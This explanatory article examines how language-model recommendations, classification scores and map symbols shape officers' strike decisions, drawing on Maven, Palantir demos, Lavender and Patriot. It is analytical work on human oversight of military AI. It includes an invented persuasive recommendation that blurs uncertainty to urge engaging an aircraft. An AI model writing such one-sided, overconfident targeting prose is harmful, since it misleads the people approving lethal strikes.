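# Written recommendations versus scores and map displays in military targeting software

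## Two ways of presenting a targeting recommendation

Targeting software helps armed forces find objects they may want to attack, identify them, and propose strikes to a person with the authority to approve or reject them. For decades such software has shown its results as numbers, symbols on a map and lists of items to check. Since about 2023 companies have been adding language models, which are AI systems that produce text in response to typed requests. An officer can now ask a question and get a written answer, which may include an argument for striking a particular target. People disagree about whether officers make better or worse decisions when they read such an argument.

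American policy leaves targeting decisions to people. *Beyond Targeting*, a study of military decision software (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), opens by quoting a March 2026 post by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." But the person who decides seldom examines the radar returns or the drone video directly. Software and staff prepare a summary for that person, and its form affects what the person can notice, doubt or ask about.

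### From detection to approval

Several people handle a target before anyone fires at it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studied Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps practised the whole sequence. They found potential targets, identified and located them, filtered out any that were not both lawful and valid, prioritised the rest, assigned them to firing units and fired.

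A planned air campaign involves more offices. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* relays a description of the steps by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*. A commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate builds a database of possible targets and lists of places, such as schools, that forces must not strike. A specialist matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. A planning directorate turns the database into a war plan, which the operations staff uses to write orders for individual units. Until recently, staff passed along much of this work on whiteboards, PowerPoint slides and paper, and by chat and email, according to remarks by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, reported in Pirate Wires.

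Air defence is more hurried because the object is already in flight and may be approaching. In an invented example, an officer has to assess an aircraft that radar has detected and the software has numbered contact 7031. The software's running estimate of the aircraft's position and movement is called a *track*. A track can be accurate to within a few metres without showing whether the aircraft is a bomber or an airliner. *Identification* is the judgement of what a tracked object is and whose side it is on. Many systems attach a number to an identification, often between 0 and 1, called a *classification score*. Contact 7031 has a hostile score of 0.71. It has not replied to an electronic identification query, it is descending, and its estimated position is 1 km outside a civilian air corridor.

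### Maven's map

The best-documented American system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a programme started in 2017 to sift drone footage with AI. In September 2026, a Pentagon official said the system had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

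The fullest public description of the screen is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Users work on a map that combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, which are trained to recognise objects in images, draw a yellow box around anything in the incoming pictures that looks like a potential target. Human analysts then check the labels.

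When a user selects one of these detections, an algorithm proposes and ranks forces that could carry out a strike. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, then pick one, order the strike and watch the result through the same sensors without leaving the map.

So the map contained advice about how to strike even before anyone added a chatbot. Ranking one aircraft above another because it can arrive sooner is not evidence that the object in the yellow box is an enemy vehicle. That judgment rests on the label and the analyst who checked it, and CSIS's account does not mention a confidence score beside the box. The quality of the label can also vary. Probasco reports that soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed an algorithm performing less well as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it.

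Approval happens in the same software. Maven sends requests up the chain of command and adapts each screen to the user's role and security clearance, so the commander who approves a strike may see a different screen from the analyst who proposed it. The last human step can be very small. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, which draws on interviews with Palantir staff in May 2026, describes trials in which a soldier approved a target and passed it on from a phone or tablet. In another example, the software sent a message straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile. Approvers in these positions have little to go on besides what the display contains.

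### The chat layer

Palantir connects language models to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). This gives users a *chat interface*, a screen where they type questions and a language model answers in sentences. According to CSIS, which reviewed unpublished Palantir documents, one tool lets Maven users query documents they upload, and another provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, to classified networks through AIP. NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025, and according to Breaking Defense (2025), recent upgrades had added language models to the system.

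In a 2023 video, Palantir used a fictional scenario to show how a chatbot could recommend ways to attack a target. An operator monitoring Eastern Europe receives an alert that military equipment has gathered in a field 30 km from friendly forces. According to AI News, the operator then types requests to identify the enemy units in the region, obtain new imagery at a resolution of one metre or better, and generate three courses of action against the equipment. *Battlefield Chat*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the rest of the scenario. An object-detection model finds a tank in the satellite image, and a drone streams video that confirms it. The chatbot then proposes using a fighter jet, long-range artillery or an infantry team with shoulder-launched missiles. The operator sends the three options to a commander, who chooses the infantry. The system writes a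 battle plan with a route to the tank, and the commander has a specialist jam the tank's communications.

The video shows most of what people now hope for and fear from prose in targeting. One person, typing ordinary English, moves from an alert to a plan without opening a second program, and does very little checking along the way. Engadget's *Palantir shows off an AI that can go to war* observed that the operator seemed to do little more than nod along, and that Palantir had not explained how it would keep the model from inventing facts. *Battlefield Chat* raised a similar worry about models that confidently give unworkable directions, and noted that the models in the demonstration were small, with 3 to 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The models of 2026 are far more capable, so error rates from 2023 are a poor guide to today's, but the complaint about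 the operator nodding along applies to models of any size.

The video was also an illustration of planned features, as CSIS points out, and was not evidence that soldiers were using them. Later demonstrations were closer to the current product. NDTV, summarising an article in *Wired*, describes one in which the software alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity and the analyst asks a chatbot about it. In March 2026 Palantir published an example in which a language-model assistant used detections from drone sensors to recommend possible next steps.

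A *written recommendation* is text in which a language model proposes a target or an action and gives reasons for it. A chat interface can also give answers that are not recommendations, such as a number when an officer asks how many fuel trucks a unit has left.

### What the language model did in the Iran war

Whether American officers have chosen targets from written recommendations is in dispute. The question became public after the United States began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. Citing two people, *The Washington Post* reported that Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance (quoted in Reece, 2026). Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles.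 Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders could have the combined system list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, rank them by strategic importance, and draw up new lists after reading damage reports.

In March 2026 a US defence official described to *MIT Technology Review* how officers might use a chatbot to rank targets, but would not confirm that anyone was doing so at the time.

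Defense One disagrees with the more dramatic reports. Relying on Joshi, it says that Claude does not itself recommend targets. It describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that helps coordinate Maven's other modules and models and simplifies the operator's job. It also points out that several of Maven's functions, including data fusion and bomb damage assessment, are older than any large language model, which suggests that the system could do without Claude.

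The first of these grounds is weaker than it looks, since a component can write recommendations even if the system could run without it. The *Post*'s wording fits either account. If "Maven, powered by Claude" ranked the targets, Claude may have read the files and chosen the order, or an older algorithm may have done the ranking while Claude passed along the request and put the result into sentences. None of these reports reproduces a recommendation as an officer would have seen it, so the dispute remains open.

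It matters which account is right because the two arrangements can fail differently, even though the officer may end up reading a paragraph in both. If a separate algorithm ranks the targets, engineers can test it by itself, and the risk from the prose is that the language model adds or omits something. If the language model both ranks the targets and writes the reasons, the officer has no separate ranking to check the text against.

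The question still applies even though the Pentagon has since barred Anthropic after a dispute over the uses of its model. Klare reports that the Pentagon has recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to take over the role.

### One contact, three presentations

A map is one way to show an officer the facts about contact 7031. The aircraft appears as a symbol just outside the shaded band that marks the civilian corridor. A short line shows its heading, and a label gives its number, the word "hostile", the score 0.71 and an arrow showing that it is descending. The officer can see at a glance how near the corridor is and what else is flying close by, but nothing on the map connects one fact with another.

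The same contact on a checklist looks like this:

- ☑ Identification query sent: no reply
- ☑ Change of altitude: descending
- ☑ Position against civilian corridor: outside by 1 km (estimate)
- ☑ Hostile score: 0.71
- ☐ Compared with civilian flight plans
- ☐ Radio warning sent and time allowed for an answer

The two blank boxes mean that nobody has yet done those things. And here is a written recommendation of 120 words, as a language model might compose it when asked to make the case that the aircraft is hostile:

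> Contact 7031 is probably hostile, and the commander should approve an engagement. The aircraft has not answered the identification query, which a friendly aircraft would have done. It is flying outside the civilian air corridor, where an airliner would have no reason to be, and it is descending, which is consistent with the start of an attack. Each sign alone might have an innocent explanation, but together they form a clear pattern of hostile behaviour. The classification model also rates the contact as probably hostile. If the aircraft stays on its present course, the time left to respond will shrink quickly, and a delay could expose friendly forces to attack. Engaging carries less risk than waiting for a reply, which may not come.

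The paragraph explains why silence, descent and position might matter together, and it points out the risk of waiting. The map and the checklist leave the officer to work these out. But the paragraph also omits or blurs some details. It replaces the score of 0.71 with "the same conclusion" and the kilometre between the aircraft and the corridor with "outside". It leaves out the flight plans, the radio warning and the fact that the position is an estimate. A model given the opposite instruction could use the same facts to describe an airliner with a faulty transponder that has strayed slightly from its route while descending to land.

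"Probably" in the first sentence is a *probability phrase*, a word or phrase that expresses how likely something is. One officer may take it to mean a 60% chance and another a 90% chance, but 0.71 is at least the same number for both.

Researchers who study displays also distinguish between status and command displays. A *status display* shows the state of the situation and leaves the user to decide what to do, as the map of contact 7031 does. A *command display*, such as a screen with only the words "ENGAGE 7031", gives an instruction without showing why. The written recommendation does not fit either description neatly, because it gives both an instruction and reasons for it.

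The reasons given with a recommendation are supposed to support *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. For example, an officer perceives that aircraft 7031 is descending, understands the descent by working out whether it looks more like an approach to an airport or to a ship, and anticipates by estimating where the aircraft will be in two minutes. A display can make one of these tasks easier and another harder.

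Designers can also combine the forms in a *hybrid output*, a recommendation made up of a few sentences of prose, a calibrated score and an evidence table. An *evidence table* is a fixed layout that lists what supports a conclusion, what contradicts it, what is unknown and what is assumed. For contact 7031, the missing flight-plan check would go under "unknown" and the accuracy of the estimated position under "assumed".

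Any of these displays can be judged by its calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statement proves right. If a system gives many contacts a hostile score of about 0.71, and about 71% of them turn out to be hostile, its scores at that level are well calibrated. *Discrimination* is how well a signal, or the person reading it, separates correct recommendations from incorrect ones. An officer who approves 90% of the correct recommendations and 90% of the incorrect ones has no discrimination, however good the software is.

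The officer can make two kinds of mistake. *Overreliance* is accepting the system's advice when it is wrong, such as approving the engagement when 7031 is an airliner. *Underreliance* is rejecting the advice when it is right, such as holding fire when 7031 is an attacker. A change to the display can easily reduce one and increase the other, so an experiment that measures only how often people agree with the software cannot show whether the change is an improvement or a new problem.

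### The two arguments

Those who favour language models in command software begin with the scattering of information. Breaking Defense describes staff officers who once spent hours or days searching incompatible databases, and who can now quickly cross-check a friendly unit's supplies, targeting data and social-media reports of unrest. Much of that gain comes from the shared database and the map, and would exist if no language model had written a word. The case for prose therefore needs a further claim, that sentences help people to interpret what the database holds. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, makes that claim in an interview that CSIS cites. Language models, in his account, can help analysts to interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, and can find patterns over time in thousands of separate detections.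 Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The information that bears on a strike is scattered among many sensors, databases and documents.
2. A language model can join this information in one text and give reasons that connect it to a proposed action.
3. A person who reads joined facts and reasons understands the situation better than a person who sees separate scores, symbols and checklists.
4. A person who understands the situation better makes better decisions about whether to approve a strike.
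5. Therefore written recommendations improve decisions about strikes.

The objection starts from the errors of chatbots. Some are obvious and others are harder to detect, as the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warned in March 2026. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, fears that approval could become "a mere formality" if people simply trust the machine, a concern that Klare reports in connection with the strike on a school in Minab, where any part that AI played remains unclear. Amaral's fear applies to every kind of automated advice, a yellow box included. The argument against prose in particular has to show that paragraphs make the problem worse:

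1. The confidence of a language model's wording does not follow the strength of the evidence behind it.
2. Readers take fluent and orderly writing as a sign that the evidence is strong.
3. An omission from a paragraph does not show, whereas an unfinished check leaves a blank box on a checklist.
4. Readers of written recommendations therefore have trouble telling weak advice from strong.
5. Therefore they accept weak advice that they would have questioned if they had seen it as a score, a map symbol or a checklist.

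## What a classification score tells an operator, and what it leaves out

The argument against written recommendations rests on the assumption that an officer who accepts a weak paragraph would have questioned the same advice given as a score. Whether that is true depends on what a score means and how people use it. The hostile score of 0.71 for contact 7031 can be read as a 71% chance that the aircraft is hostile only if someone has checked the classifier against real outcomes in similar conditions.

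### How a classifier produces a score

A classifier is a program that sorts objects into categories based on measurements. For a radar contact, these might be speed, rate of descent, distance from a civilian corridor, and whether the aircraft has replied to an identification query. For a drone image, they are the brightness values of the pixels, which a neural network combines layer by layer into larger patterns such as edges and outlines.

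The classifier then weighs the evidence. In the simplest design each feature adds or subtracts points. With invented weights, contact 7031 might start at −1.6, because most aircraft are not hostile, and gain 1.2 for its silence, 0.8 for its descent and 0.5 for being outside the corridor. The total, usually written *z*, is 0.9. The logistic function squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

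For z = 0.9 the result is 0.71. An error in any measurement, including the aircraft's estimated position, affects the score.

Developers set the weights by training the model on past examples whose true identity they know. An algorithm adjusts the weights until hostile examples score close to 1 and the others close to 0. This doesn't guarantee that the scores will be well calibrated. Training can keep pushing a large network's scores towards 0 and 1 even after the network sorts the training examples correctly, which makes it overconfident on new ones. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that forecasts a 90% chance of rain when it rains on only 70% of the days with that forecast.

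### Measuring calibration

Engineers test a classifier's calibration by grouping its past scores and comparing each group's average score with the share of cases that turned out as predicted. Plotting the results gives a calibration curve, which follows the diagonal if the classifier is well calibrated and falls below it at high scores if the classifier is overconfident.

Suppose that a classifier has scored 20 contacts whose identity later became known:

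| Hostile score | Contacts | Hostile in fact | Share hostile | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 70% | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 1.6 |

The lower of the curve's two points lies on the diagonal, and the upper one is 20 percentage points below it. The average gap, weighted by the number of contacts in each group, is the *expected calibration error*, here 0.10.

The last column leads to the *Brier score*, the average squared distance between each score *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a hostile contact and 0 for any other:

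Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

Among contacts that scored 0.9, each hostile one adds 0.01 to the sum and each harmless one adds 0.81. The total is 4.1, so the Brier score, where lower is better, is 4.1 / 20 = 0.205. If the engineers relabel every 0.9 as 0.7, the calibration error falls to zero and the Brier score falls to 0.185.

The Brier score does not fall further because relabelling leaves three harmless contacts in the same group as seven hostile ones, and calibration cannot separate them. A program that gave all 20 contacts a score of 0.45, the overall share of hostile ones, would also be perfectly calibrated, but it would be useless for choosing between them, and its Brier score would be about 0.25.

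Miscalibrated scores are easy to correct. One common method, temperature scaling, divides *z*, the score's log-odds, by a constant chosen from past results. With a constant of 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75, and the order of the contacts stays the same. Nizri and colleagues used a more flexible method on a rain-forecasting network and cut its calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008. Its Brier score improved only from 0.153 to 0.142, and its accuracy stayed at about 80%.

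### When hostile objects are rare

Even a good classifier can be wrong in most of its alarms. Take one that catches 92% of hostile objects and wrongly flags 8% of the others, and let it examine 1,000 contacts, of which 5% are hostile:

| | Hostile | Not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 46 | 76 | 122 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 874 | 878 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 122 alarms, 46 are correct, or about 38%. There are so many harmless contacts that the 8% wrongly flagged outnumber the 92% of hostile contacts correctly flagged. The same classifier would be right in 92% of its alarms if half of the contacts were hostile, and in about 10% if only 1% were. An officer who hears that the system is "92% accurate" and sees an alarm may easily conclude that the contact is 92% likely to be hostile.

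A score can overstate the chance that an object is hostile if hostile objects are rarer in the area than in the data used to calibrate the classifier. Suppose developers calibrate a classifier on test data in which half the objects are hostile, so that a score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one that an object is hostile. In an area where only 5% are hostile, the prior odds are 19 times lower, so the same score corresponds to a chance of about 32% if nothing else has changed. The software can correct for this, but only if someone has a reasonable estimate of how common hostile objects are there that day.

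If a second classifier, equally good and making its errors independently, also flags the contact, the chance that it is hostile rises from 38% to about 87%. If both classifiers work from the same radar track, they are likely to make the same mistakes, and the second alarm adds much less. An operator cannot tell from the two scores alone whether the errors are independent.

### Thresholds

A score turns into a label such as "hostile" when it passes a threshold, and choosing the threshold means putting a price on mistakes. If the chance that a contact is hostile is *p*, holding fire has an average cost of *p* times the cost of a missed attacker. Engaging has an average cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of hitting something harmless. Engaging is the cheaper choice when

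p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply this rule to software that warns of cyberattacks. They count a missed attack as ten times worse than a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 0.09. Their simulated analysts missed more attacks when they acted only on uncalibrated scores of at least 0.7. No people took part, so the result illustrates the arithmetic but does not show how real analysts behave.

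For a strike, the relative harm of the two errors may be reversed. If a commander considers shooting down an airliner ten times worse than missing an attacker, the threshold is 0.91. Contact 7031, at 0.71, would pass the first threshold by a wide margin but fail this one. A system can sensibly use the low threshold to draw an officer's attention to a contact and the high one to propose an engagement. The danger is that an officer may read a label produced by the low threshold as if the contact had passed the high one.

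### Unfamiliar objects and false precision

A classifier can only choose among the categories its developers gave it. Many networks calculate a total for each category and convert the totals into shares that add up to 1. If a weather balloon produces totals of 4 for "fighter", 1 for "airliner" and 0 for "helicopter", its fighter score is 0.94. The high score means only that "fighter" fits much better than the two alternatives, whether or not the balloon resembles the fighters in the training data. Developers can add a separate test for objects unlike anything in that data, but the test has to work on a great variety of strange inputs, and an enemy has good reason to supply new ones.

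Decimals can also make a score look more precise than it is. If engineers checked the score of 0.71 against 100 similar contacts and found 71 hostile, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about 0.62 to 0.80, so the difference between a contact at 0.71 and another at 0.73 would not be meaningful. Rounding helps, and so does stating the score as a frequency. Gardony and colleagues, who work on displays for the US Army's target-recognition software, recommend frequencies such as "1 out of 10" because people understand them better than percentages, especially those less comfortable with numbers.

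### Lavender and Patriot

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Lavender, an Israeli military system, rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. His sources, Israeli intelligence officers, said that it had at one point marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army approved wider use after a check of several hundred cases found the system was right about 90% of the time. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

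If the reported figures are right, the 10% amounts to 3,700 of the 37,000 people. An operator could not work out that total from one person's rating of 80, or tell whether the 80 was a probability or only a place in a ranking. The meaning of "militant" also varied. One source told Abraham that the number of targets depended on where officers set the bar, and that a broader definition had brought in police and civil defence workers. Two people could therefore read the same rating correctly but disagree about what it measured.

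Abraham also reported that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. Citing later reporting, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept. Their argument answers the charge that officers blindly followed a machine, but it makes the confidence threshold more important, because a commander who lowers it accepts more mistaken identifications across thousands of people at once.

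The American Patriot air-defence missile system, which gave no such rating, misidentified friendly aircraft during the 2003 Iraq war. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path met the numerical criteria for one. A British board of inquiry found those criteria too broad for the threat in Iraq. The Tornado had not answered the battery's identification query, probably because its equipment had failed. On 2 April Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after another misidentification.

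The battery that fired at the Tornado acted on a category, which looks the same on a screen whether an object fits the criteria closely or only just. Hostile missiles were also rare. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Software that mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. The board also noted that the crews had learned to trust the software.

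The crews in these cases were misled without fluent prose, but the cases do not show that a written paragraph would have served them better. A paragraph citing the Tornado's flight path and its lack of response to identification signals would have made the wrong classification persuasive.

### Disclosing reliability to soldiers and pilots

Experiments on combat identification show how people respond when they learn how often a system is right. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises a Canadian military project on a rifle-mounted device that sends a laser query. A transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the target may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend with a broken transponder, the same ambiguity as the silence of contact 7031.

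Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 people use a simulated version of the device and told half of them how reliable it was. They recorded how often participants shot enemies and how often they shot friends, and used both rates to calculate each person's general readiness to fire. They could also calculate the best level of readiness for each version of the device from the share of enemies and the rewards and penalties in the simulation. Comparing the two levels showed whether people relied on the device too much or too little.

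Participants who did not know the device's reliability estimated it poorly, while those who did know it adjusted their readiness to fire more appropriately as it changed. But beliefs about the device had no strong direct link with how much people relied on it. Those beliefs were associated with trust, which was in turn associated with reliance, so a soldier could know the correct reliability figure and still not act on it.

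In another experiment, published in full in 2011, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson tested ways to display reliability. One display showed it as a proportion, and another used a graphic that dimmed and broke up as reliability fell. They also compared showing reliability together with the identification against showing it separately. Bryant reports that the degrading graphic helped participants tell friends from enemies, and that the combined display led to more appropriate reliance. A score in the corner of the screen may therefore be less useful than the same information built into the symbol an officer is already looking at.

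People who know only a system's overall reliability still have to guess which cases it gets wrong. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied 30 instructor pilots who used a neural network to detect and handle ice on their aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the system's overall reliability, and half saw its confidence change as they flew. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the system's accuracy more precisely, and more often reversed their first response when that response failed.

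This is some of the best evidence for numeric confidence, because the participants were experts and the experimenters counted stalls, which matter in flight. But part of the benefit came from second attempts. A pilot who feels that the aircraft is still handling badly can try something else. An officer can withdraw an approval before a missile is launched, but seldom afterwards.

In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) gave 41 people a target-detection aid that was described as either an expert or a novice and stated 75%, 50% or 25% confidence. People were more willing to comply with a highly confident expert aid, so the aid's described expertise affected how they responded to the number.

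### Whether better scores lead to better decisions

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) distinguished relying on a system at the right times from making more correct decisions. They asked 72 online workers to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each worker judged 40 more, making a first prediction and then choosing whether to switch to the AI's. Some workers also saw the AI's confidence, expressed as "correct N times out of 10". The experimenters had checked that these figures were well calibrated, and they chose equal numbers of cases from five levels of confidence.

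Workers who saw the AI's confidence figure switched to its answer much more often when the figure was above 80%, and seemed to switch less when it was below 60%. Workers who didn't see it switched about equally often at every level. But seeing the figure didn't make their final answers more accurate. On their own, the workers were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them. A low confidence figure helped little when workers had no better answer of their own, and when confidence was high they usually agreed with the AI already.

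A low score is most useful to a targeting officer when it prompts a check that brings in new information. An officer who sees 0.71 can learn something the classifier did not have by calling the aircraft on the radio, but probably not by looking at the same symbol for another ten seconds. But some extra knowledge may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues told some of their participants that they could see a person's marital status, which the AI could not, and it made no significant difference.

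Nizri and colleagues tested whether calibrating a score changes how people respond to it. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people made loan decisions and could revise each one after seeing a forecast of repayment, with small bonuses for good decisions. Different groups saw raw scores, calibrated scores, or scores that the experimenters had adjusted further to allow for how people respond to probabilities.

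Calibration alone made almost no difference to how closely people's decisions followed the forecasts. When the software also altered the calibrated forecasts, decisions followed the numbers significantly more closely in both experiments, though participants' stated trust hardly changed. The alteration is based on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, which holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. With the setting Nizri and colleagues used, people respond to a stated 90% roughly as if it were 79%. The software therefore overstates high probabilities and understates low ones, so an event with an 80% chance might appear as 90%.

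Such a correction would be hard to defend in a strike display because it shows a number that is no longer true. An officer who later learned to read scores literally would overestimate the evidence, and so would a lawyer who was given the figure. Closer agreement with a forecast is also not the same as a better decision. Still, the result weakens the idea that engineers can fix a targeting display by calibrating the classifier behind it. It is weaker evidence about trained officers, since the participants were online workers with little at stake.

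Experience with a system may affect an operator's trust more than how the screen shows the system's confidence. Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues (2020), in *In Automation We Trust*, had people help train an image classifier by reviewing 25 of its labels, with one of seven displays of its confidence. Those who saw only high-confidence cases later changed fewer of its labels and trusted it more, and the cases people had seen affected their trust more than the display did. An officer who trains mainly on clear targets could trust the software too much when faced with a doubtful one.

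Kahn and colleagues found that future officers respond to information about reliability. In their study, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail, and then received advice from an AI or a human analyst. The only information about the adviser's reliability was a sentence saying that the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers at a rate of 0.085 for well-tested advisers and 0.046 for the others. Among 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022, the rates were nearly equal, at 0.117 and 0.114.

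Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, however, the advice was right or wrong at random, so cadets who gave more weight to the "well-tested" adviser were relying on a label that did not predict whether the advice was right. Trusting such labels is reasonable if armed forces describe their systems honestly and test them in the conditions where they will use them. Otherwise, it leads to overreliance.

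## Showing uncertain position and identity on a map

Contact 7031's score depends partly on the aircraft's estimated distance from the civilian corridor. The map places the aircraft 1 km outside the corridor. Airliners fly in such corridors, as did the Iranian one that the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, so an officer needs to know how reliable that estimate is.

### How a tracker estimates position

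A tracker is a program that turns a series of radar readings into a track. For each object, it stores a best estimate of position and velocity. It also stores a *covariance*, a table of numbers showing the likely size of the errors in the estimate and how errors in different directions vary together.

The usual method, the Kalman filter, repeats two steps. The tracker first predicts the object's current position from its last estimated position and velocity, and enlarges the covariance because the velocity may be slightly wrong or the object may have turned. When the next radar reading arrives, the tracker then averages it with the prediction, giving more weight to whichever is more precise.

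Suppose the prediction puts the aircraft 2.6 km outside the corridor, with a standard deviation (a typical size of error) of 2.0 km. A new reading puts it 0.1 km outside, with a standard deviation of 1.5 km. The calculation is:

weight of the new reading = 2.0² / (2.0² + 1.5²) = 0.64

new estimate = 2.6 − 0.64 × (2.6 − 0.1) = 1.0 km

new standard deviation = √((1 − 0.64) × 2.0²) = 1.2 km

The result is more precise than either the prediction or the reading alone. Suppose the standard deviation in the other direction, parallel to the corridor's edge, is 0.4 km. Errors are often larger in one direction than the other, because at long range a radar usually measures an object's distance more precisely than its side-to-side position.

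The covariance for 7031's position then holds 1.2² = 1.44 and 0.4² = 0.16, with zeros to show that the two errors are unrelated. To put this on a map, the software draws an ellipse around the estimated position that extends *k* standard deviations in each direction. If the errors follow a bell curve,

chance that the aircraft is inside the ellipse = 1 − e^(−k²/2)

The software can choose any value of *k*, and all of these ellipses describe the same uncertainty about 7031:

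| Chance that the ellipse contains the aircraft | k | Half-axis toward the corridor | Half-axis along the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 1.00 | 1.2 km | 0.4 km |
| 50% | 1.18 | 1.4 km | 0.5 km |
| 95% | 2.45 | 2.9 km | 1.0 km |
| 99% | 3.03 | 3.6 km | 1.2 km |

The 95% ellipse reaches well into the corridor. The chance that the aircraft is inside the corridor depends only on the error in that direction. The corridor's edge is 1 km from the estimated position, or 1 / 1.2 = 0.83 standard deviations, so the chance is about 20% if the error follows a bell curve. An officer judging by eye would probably guess higher, because about 29% of the ellipse's area overlaps the corridor and the drawing doesn't show that the aircraft is more likely to be near the middle of the ellipse than near its rim.

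The sentence "it is outside the corridor" leaves out the 20% chance that the aircraft is inside it. This omission is serious in the written recommendation for 7031, because its argument that an airliner would have no reason to be there depends on the aircraft being outside the corridor. The invented classifier from the previous section depends much less on the aircraft's position. Its score would fall from 0.71 to 0.60 if the aircraft were inside the corridor, and weighting the two scores by their probabilities gives 0.69.

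A language model could also write "there is a 20% chance that the aircraft is inside the corridor", which answers the officer's question more directly than an ellipse does. But the model needs the covariance to calculate that probability. If the software gives it only an estimated position, any percentage it writes will be unfounded.

An ellipse covers only the errors that the tracker's designers allowed for. If a radar is out of alignment, or the tracker has attached one aircraft's readings to another aircraft's track, the ellipse may be small and in the wrong place.

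### Standard symbols for identity

The Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014) sets out how American command systems draw objects on a map. A frame around each symbol shows whose side the object is on, through its shape, its colour and its outline. These are the identities that matter most for a contact like 7031:

| Identity | Frame | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Yellow, dotted | The track has not gone through the identification process |
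| Unknown | Yellow, solid | Someone has evaluated the track but not identified it |
| Suspect | Red, dotted | The track is potentially hostile because of its characteristics, behaviour, origin or nationality |
| Hostile | Red, solid | The track's characteristics, behaviour or origin indicate a threat to friendly forces |

Symbols for friends have cyan frames, and those for neutrals have green ones. A hostile label "does not necessarily imply clearance to engage", so approving a strike remains a separate decision. The Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2022) has since replaced the 2014 edition, and NATO (2023) publishes its own set of symbols.

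None of these definitions includes a probability, so a score of 0.71 might make 7031 a suspect under one force's rules and a hostile under another's. The symbols for suspects and hostiles have the same colour and shape and differ only in their outline, which an officer could easily miss on a busy screen.

Uncertainty about position can also affect the identity label. Operators use the code word "zombie" for a suspect aircraft that obeys air traffic control rules or follows a recognised traffic pattern. Contact 7031 might get this label if its estimated position were a little more than a kilometre to one side, a shift smaller than the estimate's standard deviation in that direction. The label would then suggest to the officer that the aircraft could be an airliner, although the evidence had hardly changed.

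### How age and track quality get lost

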